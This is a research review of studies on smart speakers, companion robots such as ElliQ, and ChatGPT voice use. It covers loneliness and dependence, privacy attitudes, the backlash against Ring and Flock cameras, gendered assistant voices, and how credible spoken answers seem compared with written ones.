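Most studies of smart speakers and loneliness gave the devices to a few older people and measured how their loneliness changed. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone used Alexa, and their average loneliness score was lower after four weeks. In *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024) asked 15 people aged 75 or over to talk to an Echo at least five times a day for four weeks. Neither study had a comparison group.

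Without a comparison group, researchers can mistake other changes for an effect of the device. People may join a loneliness study at a bad moment and feel better a month later anyway. They also get visits and attention. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being* (2022), McCloud, Perez and colleagues phoned their 39 participants every week to help with the speaker, and for someone who lives alone, a weekly call may matter as much as the speaker.

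*Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* compared two groups that both had a device, one with a screen and the other with sound only. Loneliness fell more in the group with screens, according to figures in a review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*. The participants' tasks included calling friends and family, so the screen may have helped by letting them see the people they called.

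The most quoted figures are for ElliQ, a lamp-shaped tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics that starts conversations by itself and offers music, games and health reminders. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% of 173 users agreed they felt less lonely with it, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better. Company staff co-wrote the paper, there was no comparison group, and the robot itself asked the questions, which may have made users reluctant to say it hadn't helped.

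Only 62% of the 278 people approached responded, and they had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. Of the respondents, 80% felt less lonely. In the worst case, where no nonrespondent felt less lonely, the share would fall to 50% of everyone approached, which is still a lot of people.

New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives ElliQ to older residents, reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This probably means that 95% of them said they felt less lonely, which is a much weaker claim than a 95% drop in loneliness. The programme had no control group, and some of the 107 were also among the 173.

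*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that some users in various studies found robots that speak first rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence. Berlinger et al. (2026) studied the ElliQ team's documents and found that preventing overdependence was among the team's principles. Having this principle doesn't show how many users would struggle without the robot.

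In the best home trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 people in Japan who lived alone and felt lonely to four weeks with a small talking robot called BOCCO emo or to no robot. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and all but four were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other. The difference of 3.1 points was less than half the 7 points that the researchers considered meaningful and had planned the trial around.

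But trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, read each message and wrote the reply that the robot spoke. Relatives could also send messages through it. The researchers think the results probably apply to automated robots as well, since users of those describe similar experiences. That seems optimistic, because participants in the trial said that replies written by humans made the exchanges feel authentic. The trial is good evidence that lonely people benefit from regular contact with a kind stranger through a machine.

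| Study | People and device | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* | 16, Alexa speaker | Nothing | Average score fell from 2.22 to 1.99 |
| *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* | 34, voice assistant with a screen | Voice assistant without a screen | Median fall of 0.45 with a screen, 0.15 without |
| Broadbent and colleagues | 173, ElliQ | Nothing | 80% agreed they felt less lonely |
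| Murayama and Takase | 68, BOCCO emo with human operators | No robot | Fell 3.1 points more than without the robot |

Reviews that pool such studies reach different conclusions depending on which studies they include. *Wired for companionship* combined 19 studies of social robots and found a sizeable drop in loneliness, of 0.59 standard deviations, but only eight of the studies had a control group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials and found a small reduction in depression across seven of them. Its estimate for loneliness, from three trials, was a drop of 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23.

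That interval is too wide to tell a large benefit from serious harm, partly because there are so few trials. With three trials, the cautious method Gou and colleagues used multiplies the standard error, about 0.44, by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Even with 1.96, the interval would run from a drop of 1.54 to a rise of 0.20, which still includes no effect.

The three trials also don't answer the question well, because none compared living with a talking device at home with living without one. In the Echo Dot trial by Shade and colleagues, both groups had Alexa, so the trial compared two sets of routines. Another trial tested a robot in care homes, and the third used a robot in weekly group sessions.

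People who feel less lonely with a robot could also come to depend on it, and may feel worse after losing it than they did before they had it. Murayama and Takase's final questionnaire went out when staff came to collect the robots, so the trial didn't measure how people felt afterward. ElliQ's users rent it from a company that has raised money from venture investors, as Moxie's maker had.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

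The largest randomised trial of spoken conversation with an AI was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, where four of the paper's eleven authors worked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of roughly 109 people.

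The researchers measured loneliness from 1 to 4. They measured emotional dependence from 1 to 5, with questions about needing the chatbot and being upset without it. Dependence was low at first, averaging 1.45 after the first week.

For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences were at most 0.04 points for loneliness and 0.11 for dependence, too small to notice in one person. The advantages shrank as daily use rose, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. These results don't support the fear that a human-sounding voice by itself makes people dependent, at least over four weeks.

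However, the researchers held usage time constant, so their comparison leaves out any effect that voice has by keeping people talking. The voice groups chatted for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one, against 4.4 for text. If longer conversations do harm, the overall effect of giving someone a voice chatbot is less favourable than this comparison suggests.

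It is unclear whether these products do harm. In a trial of ChatGPT, people who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so a breakup during the trial, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out the season or the holidays as the cause.

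These findings are only a rough guide to a kitchen speaker. An Echo that gets eight requests a day, at perhaps ten seconds each, is used for little more than a minute a day, and asking for a timer offers little to get attached to. The participants were told to talk for at least five minutes, were about 40 on average, and each had a private conversation partner, whereas a kitchen speaker is in a room that other people use. People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke, which the researchers suggest may be because others can't overhear typing.

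Other differences could make people more dependent on a speaker than the trial participants were on ChatGPT. An older person who lives alone can talk to a speaker all day without picking up a phone or feeling embarrassed in front of others. In an exploratory analysis, older participants tended to end the trial more dependent on ChatGPT. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while people keep a speaker for years.

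### What Gallup's survey of young people can't show

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

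Lonely people may be more likely to try an AI companion, so a link between using one and being lonely doesn't show that companions make young people lonely. Suppose that 30% of young people are lonely, and that 45% of the lonely ones use an AI companion, compared with 28% of the others. About 33% would then use one overall, as in the survey, and 41% of users would be lonely, compared with 25% of everyone else. In this example the companions have no effect on loneliness, and the gap comes entirely from who chooses to use them. A third factor could also produce the gap, such as a move to a new town that leaves someone lonely and spending more time online.

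Gallup asked each person only once, as the surveys of children's chatbot use did, and its researchers say they can't tell what caused what. Following the same people for several years would help show which came first, though it wouldn't rule out a third factor. In most countries, young people's most common rating for the quality of their AI companionship was medium, which suggests fairly mild attachment. But almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

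The survey covers AI in general, and most of these conversations probably happen on phones. But it shows that many young people already turn to software for company, and a bedside speaker that can hold an open-ended conversation gives them another place to do so.

### LLM-based assistants at home

No published trial seems to have measured reliance or loneliness among people using Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI at home. Amazon's figures on increased talking don't measure either, since people may be talking more because they are repeating themselves or trying new features.

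The closest research concerns robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 older people in London and eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that runs on a language model. They liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the robot taking the place of human contact. Better models will probably fix the slow replies and shallow conversation. But a robot that converses well would make the loss of human contact a more pressing concern, especially if relatives and care services visit less because the robot works well.

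## Do these products change what people expect of machines and of privacy?

Owners seem to worry less about a smart speaker once they use it every day, but many still object to it. In American surveys, the share of owners bothered by constant listening rose between 2017 and 2022, and a 2026 advertisement for Amazon's Ring cameras provoked a public backlash. Studies of adults have found little sign that giving orders to an assistant makes them ruder to other people. The effect with the best experimental evidence is that people find an answer slightly more credible when they hear it than when they read it.

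### Resignation or a reasonable trade?

Many people keep a speaker whose recording rules they dislike. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, suggest one reason, which is that people want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this digital resignation and consider it a rational response. They argue that ordinary company practices encourage it, such as explaining data use so vaguely that customers give up trying to understand it. If they are right, someone who taps "accept" may have given up on controlling their data without agreeing with the terms.

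The rival explanation is that people weigh the benefits against the risks and decide the speaker is worth it. Vermeulen and Mols, in *The Role of Imagined Sociotechnical Affordances*, used this idea to analyse interviews with 22 members of Dutch families and focus groups with 29 students in 2021. Paul, a father of two, described a clear benefit, saying his family used their Google speakers every day and never touched a light switch any more. People without a speaker talked more about losing control of their data or becoming lazy.

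Both accounts predict that a worried person may keep the speaker, but they differ on how that person would respond to better privacy terms. Someone who has made a trade should be interested in an easy way to delete recordings, while someone who is resigned won't bother because they doubt that it works.

In *Mostly Harmless?*, Waldecker, Martin and Hoffmann found both kinds of reasoning among 19 speaker owners in Germany. Andrea, 25, assumed that the companies could still access anything she had deleted. Her suspicion was reasonable, since the American government later accused Amazon of keeping transcripts after parents had deleted the recordings. As the trade account predicts, Julian, 42, preferred Apple because he thought Amazon's assistant passed his data on to advertisers.

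The German researchers prefer the term "pragmatic fatalism" for much of what they heard. Owners accepted the criticism of the companies, decided that it didn't matter for their own lives, and stopped thinking about it. This is milder than resignation, because it needn't involve distress.

The best-known numbers on resignation come from a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users by Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper. In it, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. But if the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the overlap would still be

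0.84 × 0.65 ≈ 0.55

or 55%. So the 58% mostly reflects how common each view was separately. It also can't show why people felt powerless. The idea that companies cultivate the feeling is an argument, and a plausible one, but Draper and Turow's article proposes a theory and doesn't test it.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes the same resignation among some users of AI chatbots, while others are cautious, inquisitive or dismissive. One resigned user wrote that anybody who wants the latest technology has to sell their privacy. People like this may have been resigned about privacy before they bought a speaker.

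### Do the objections fade with use?

Few studies have followed the same people over time, which is necessary to show that living with a listening device changes them. *Only If It Affects Me!* (Haug, Lanza and Gewald, 2021) followed 24 people in Germany for six months and confronted them three times with something designed to make them worry about privacy. Such worries mainly discouraged people from adopting a speaker and mattered less once they were using it. Participants said they would give up the speaker only if a problem affected them directly, and they dismissed information about the consequences of data leaks elsewhere.

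This fits the claim that people get used to being recorded, but it has other explanations. After six months without a visible problem, a person has some evidence that the speaker is harmless and might sensibly worry less. The study also had no comparison group of similar people without a speaker.

In a much more intrusive Finnish study, published in 2012, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put video cameras with microphones into ten volunteer households for six months and logged the residents' use of phones, computers and television. Residents sought ways to keep some things private, and the researchers described how people can get used to surveillance that they still oppose. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common that is.

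The longest recent study comes from Jordan, where families often employ live-in domestic workers. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) analysed 30 interviews from 2022 and 28 from 2025, with 16 people taking part both times. By 2025, monitoring had become more normal, and employers increasingly justified it as legal, where earlier they had cited security. The researchers attribute this to a 2023 data protection law that raised awareness of privacy but left unclear what it required inside private homes, so employers could read it as permission.

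According to the participant lists, eight of the 16 people who returned were regulators, lawyers or activists, four were employers and four were domestic workers. Most of the homes had cameras and only a few had speakers. The new law came between the two rounds, so the study can't separate the law's effect from that of living with the devices.

One woman in the study who looked after children said in 2022 that "it feels like I have no space of my own". Workers changed their behaviour because they knew someone might be watching, but they had not accepted being watched. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, a migrant domestic worker can't resign or leave the country without her employer's written approval. An observer who saw only her behaviour could easily mistake fear for a change of attitude.

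Repeated surveys of owners suggest that they have not become less concerned about privacy. Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) reports that 47% of American owners said it bothered them that their speaker was always listening, up from 38% in 2017. The surveys sampled different people, and later buyers may have been warier than the enthusiasts who bought first. If half of the 2022 owners had already had a speaker in 2017 and felt the same as before, 56% of the newcomers would have to be bothered to bring the total to 47%. That is possible, but a large fall in concern among the early owners would require an even higher share of newcomers to be bothered, which seems unlikely.

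Concern also rose outside these homes. In *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020), a third of American adults named recording as a top reason for not buying a speaker, more than twice the share in 2018. The news stories about human reviewers came out between the two surveys and probably explain much of the rise. In a YouGov survey, 58% of owners and 57% of people without a speaker worried about hackers. Since 54% of owners trusted the manufacturer to keep their information safe, at least 12% must have had both that trust and the worry about hackers.

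### Do people talk differently near a speaker?

Some people say these products change what they expect of machines and of privacy. In the Saudi study by Alorini and colleagues, one participant felt as if the device was always listening. One said they had turned the assistant off "many times" to talk privately. In Jordan, the change in behaviour was a response to an employer's camera.

These are all self-reports. Nobody seems to have measured how the same household talks with and without a speaker in the room, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be large in homes where people discuss sensitive matters, such as an asylum case, and close to zero in others.

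A smart speaker can also lead people to say more. Penn State described an experiment in which researchers programmed one to make short sounds such as "hmmm" and "uh-huh" while people talked to it. Users took these as signs of attention and disclosed more about their feelings. The researchers think this could be a form of emotional support. A company that wants more personal data could use the same technique, and it would work without changing anyone's view of privacy, because people respond to the sounds out of conversational habit.

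### The backlash against Ring

In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that links a neighbourhood's cameras and uses AI to look for a lost dog. Creative Good's *It's time to get rid of networked cameras* (2026), a critic's newsletter, reproduces the advertisement's aerial view of a suburb, in which blue circles show the cameras' reach. One viewer commented that there could hardly be a better advertisement for getting rid of a Ring camera. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove asked why the cameras couldn't also track people if they can track dogs (Solove (2026), in *Three TV Commercials Show What’s Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI*).

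Ring had also agreed to work with Flock Safety, a company that runs licence-plate cameras for police, as Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) had reported the previous October. Within about two weeks of the advertisement, Ring cancelled the partnership, saying the project would have taken more time and resources than it expected. Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) attributes the decision to the backlash, which is hard to doubt given the timing. But the advertisement was about Search Party, not Flock. Dropping a partner that many customers had probably never heard of was a smaller loss for Amazon than giving up the feature.

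By August, the anger had also led dozens of cities and agencies to drop Flock, according to *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). These customers feared that immigration authorities could use the data, and news had emerged of police officers looking people up for personal reasons. Flock also abandoned a system that alerted police to the sound of screaming, according to *In Light of Overwhelming Backlash, Flock Cancels Creepy Audio Surveillance Feature* (Wilkins, 2026). Of these cases, that system is the closest to a smart speaker, because its microphones listened for a particular sound.

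These events show that years of doorbell cameras had not made Americans indifferent. People who had accepted a camera for watching their own front step objected when they saw it as part of a network, much as the theory of contextual integrity would predict. The events also fit Draper and Turow's theory, in which resigned people think that objecting is useless. Here objecting worked, because a city council can cancel a contract and a large company cares how the public receives an advertisement that cost millions of dollars. Someone who dislikes a setting in the Alexa app has no comparable power.

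The backlash is weaker evidence of how many people object, because online comments come from people angry enough to write them. *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (Kenney, 2026) reported in June that owners were starting to remove their cameras, but there seems to be no public count of removals. An outdoor camera also films strangers and can help the police find them, so someone who objects to one may not object to a speaker in their own kitchen.

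### Why people give up their speakers

There is little research on people who stop using a smart speaker. In a 2019 American survey, 44% of owners said they used theirs more than at first, and 21% said they used it less. MarTech's *Privacy issues may be hurting smart speaker market growth* suggests privacy as the reason for the decline, but the survey had no question about why people used their speakers less. Boredom would explain it just as well, since a speaker used for tasks like setting timers offers little new after the first month.

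In American interviews by Lau and colleagues, many people without a speaker saw no use for one, and others distrusted the companies. The Germans in Haug and colleagues' study said they would stop using theirs only after direct harm. When the Saudi researchers described a speaker buying something without permission, participants said they would cancel the order, remove their credit card or turn off shopping. These responses address a specific harm, and most leave the speaker in place.

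The lack of data on people who quit also distorts surveys of owners. Suppose 100 people buy a speaker and 40 of them dislike its constant listening. If half of those 40 get rid of the speaker, 20 of the remaining 80 owners dislike the listening. The share has fallen from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. This could explain why YouGov found that people who had owned a speaker for over two years tended to be fonder of it. The rise from 38% to 47% is also more striking because it happened even though the most worried owners could get rid of their speakers.

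### Female voices that take orders

In 2019 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report named after the reply Siri's female voice gave when a user called it a "bitch". According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, the report argued that assistants' built-in submissiveness influences how people speak to female voices. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists concerns including that assistants reinforce gender bias and model acceptance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse. MIT Technology Review reported that UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore voices that sound neither male nor female.

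The companies defended the female voice by saying that customers liked it. Daniel Rausch, an Amazon executive, said in 2018 that the company's research had found a woman's voice more "sympathetic". UNESCO's argument is a partial reply to this, since people may prefer a woman's voice for a helper because they expect women to help. Apple rewrote Siri's reply to insults, and in 2021 it began asking English-speaking users to choose a voice instead of giving them a female one.

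UNESCO argues, without a direct test, that voice assistants cause bias. Experiments do show that people apply their existing stereotypes to machines. In a 1997 study at Stanford, people rated a computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more informative about computers. UNESCO worries that the influence also runs the other way, and that years of ordering "Alexa" about affect how people treat a waitress or a daughter.

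Later experiments have mostly measured what people think of the voice. In *Trust in gendered voice assistants*, 343 people listened to a male, female or ambiguous voice talk about a topic that people associate with men, with women or with neither, then reported how far they trusted what they heard. This helps a company choose a voice, but it doesn't show how listeners treat women. There are still reasons to change the default without such proof. A company can easily offer several voices, and an assistant that flirts when someone insults it is badly designed whatever its effect on that person.

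### Are adults getting ruder?

These products probably don't change people's expectations much. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin of Brigham Young University (BYU) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They had expected rudeness to assistants to affect how people treat one another, but found little reason to worry about adults, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). The work was preliminary and covered only college students (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). It was also not an experiment, so it could have missed an effect if naturally polite people happened to give the most orders.

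In an experiment by Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues (2024, *Communication style adaptation in human-computer interaction*), 133 people talked to a voice assistant that was either polite or not, and that spoke either naturally or like a machine. People adapted to both qualities during the conversation, apparently without noticing, but the effect was gone in a second conversation. This suggests that people match an assistant's style to make the exchange work and then stop.

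The null result is some evidence against a large after-effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. With 133 people split into two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an after-effect of about half a standard deviation. The participants had also talked to the assistant only once, whereas a family may give an Echo thousands of orders a year. In one experiment, children did carry a habit from a talking character over to their parents, but mostly as a joke.

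Burton and Gaskin thought that machines with faces and expressive movements would affect people more. LLM-based assistants may also make users more polite to the device, because a curt command no longer works better than a polite request. There seems to be no study of this in homes.

### Is a spoken answer more believable?

*Is Hearing Really Believing?*, by Gaiser and Utz, reports two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. The second confirmed the main result of the first. Each person got answers to six questions, such as how many bones the body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Half of the answers contained errors, such as advice to feed the wolf. One group read each answer as a search-engine snippet, and the other heard the same words in Alexa's voice. Both groups rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

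| | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.73 | 5.85 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Answers with errors | 5.16 | 5.49 | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Cost of the errors | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Errors reduced the credibility of both written and spoken answers, but by about a third less for spoken ones. People rated a wrong spoken answer about as credible as the average written answer, counting both right and wrong ones.

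Across all answers, the advantage for speech was about a quarter of a standard deviation in both experiments. For a difference of *d* standard deviations, the chance that a random listener gives a higher rating than a random reader is

chance = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* = 0.25 this comes to 57%, compared with 50% if speech made no difference. That is a small effect on one answer, though assistants give a great many answers.

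In the first experiment, leaving out the source made written answers seem less credible but had no such effect on spoken ones. In the second, it lowered the credibility of neither, so the first result may have been chance. In both experiments, listeners rated an answer without a source as credible as one from a reputable source. This matters for smart speakers without screens, which often give no source.

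Gaiser and Utz gave both of their groups a single answer, either written or spoken, so they did not test the common comparison between a speaker's one answer and a search engine's list of links. A list lets people notice when one link contradicts another, so the gap could be wider in daily life than in the study. It could also be narrowing, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links.

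Other experiments broadly support this. The University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading* describes one where a text listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis, then said that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed such contradictions less often when listening than when reading. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used what looked like an AI chatbot. Those who heard its answers as well as reading them found it more human and rated its information as more accurate.

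Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting, so they show how people react to a voice but not whether owning a speaker makes them more trusting over time. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an account of Gaiser's doctoral thesis, says that users like the convenience of speakers and rarely question the answers. Gaiser suggests interactive checks to help people spot false information, but warns that these work only if people use them.

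Showing a source on a screen may not be enough either. *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025) tested seven forms of answer that combined pictures, text and links on 300 children and adults, while a hidden person operated the assistant. Younger adults generally had high trust in the answers.
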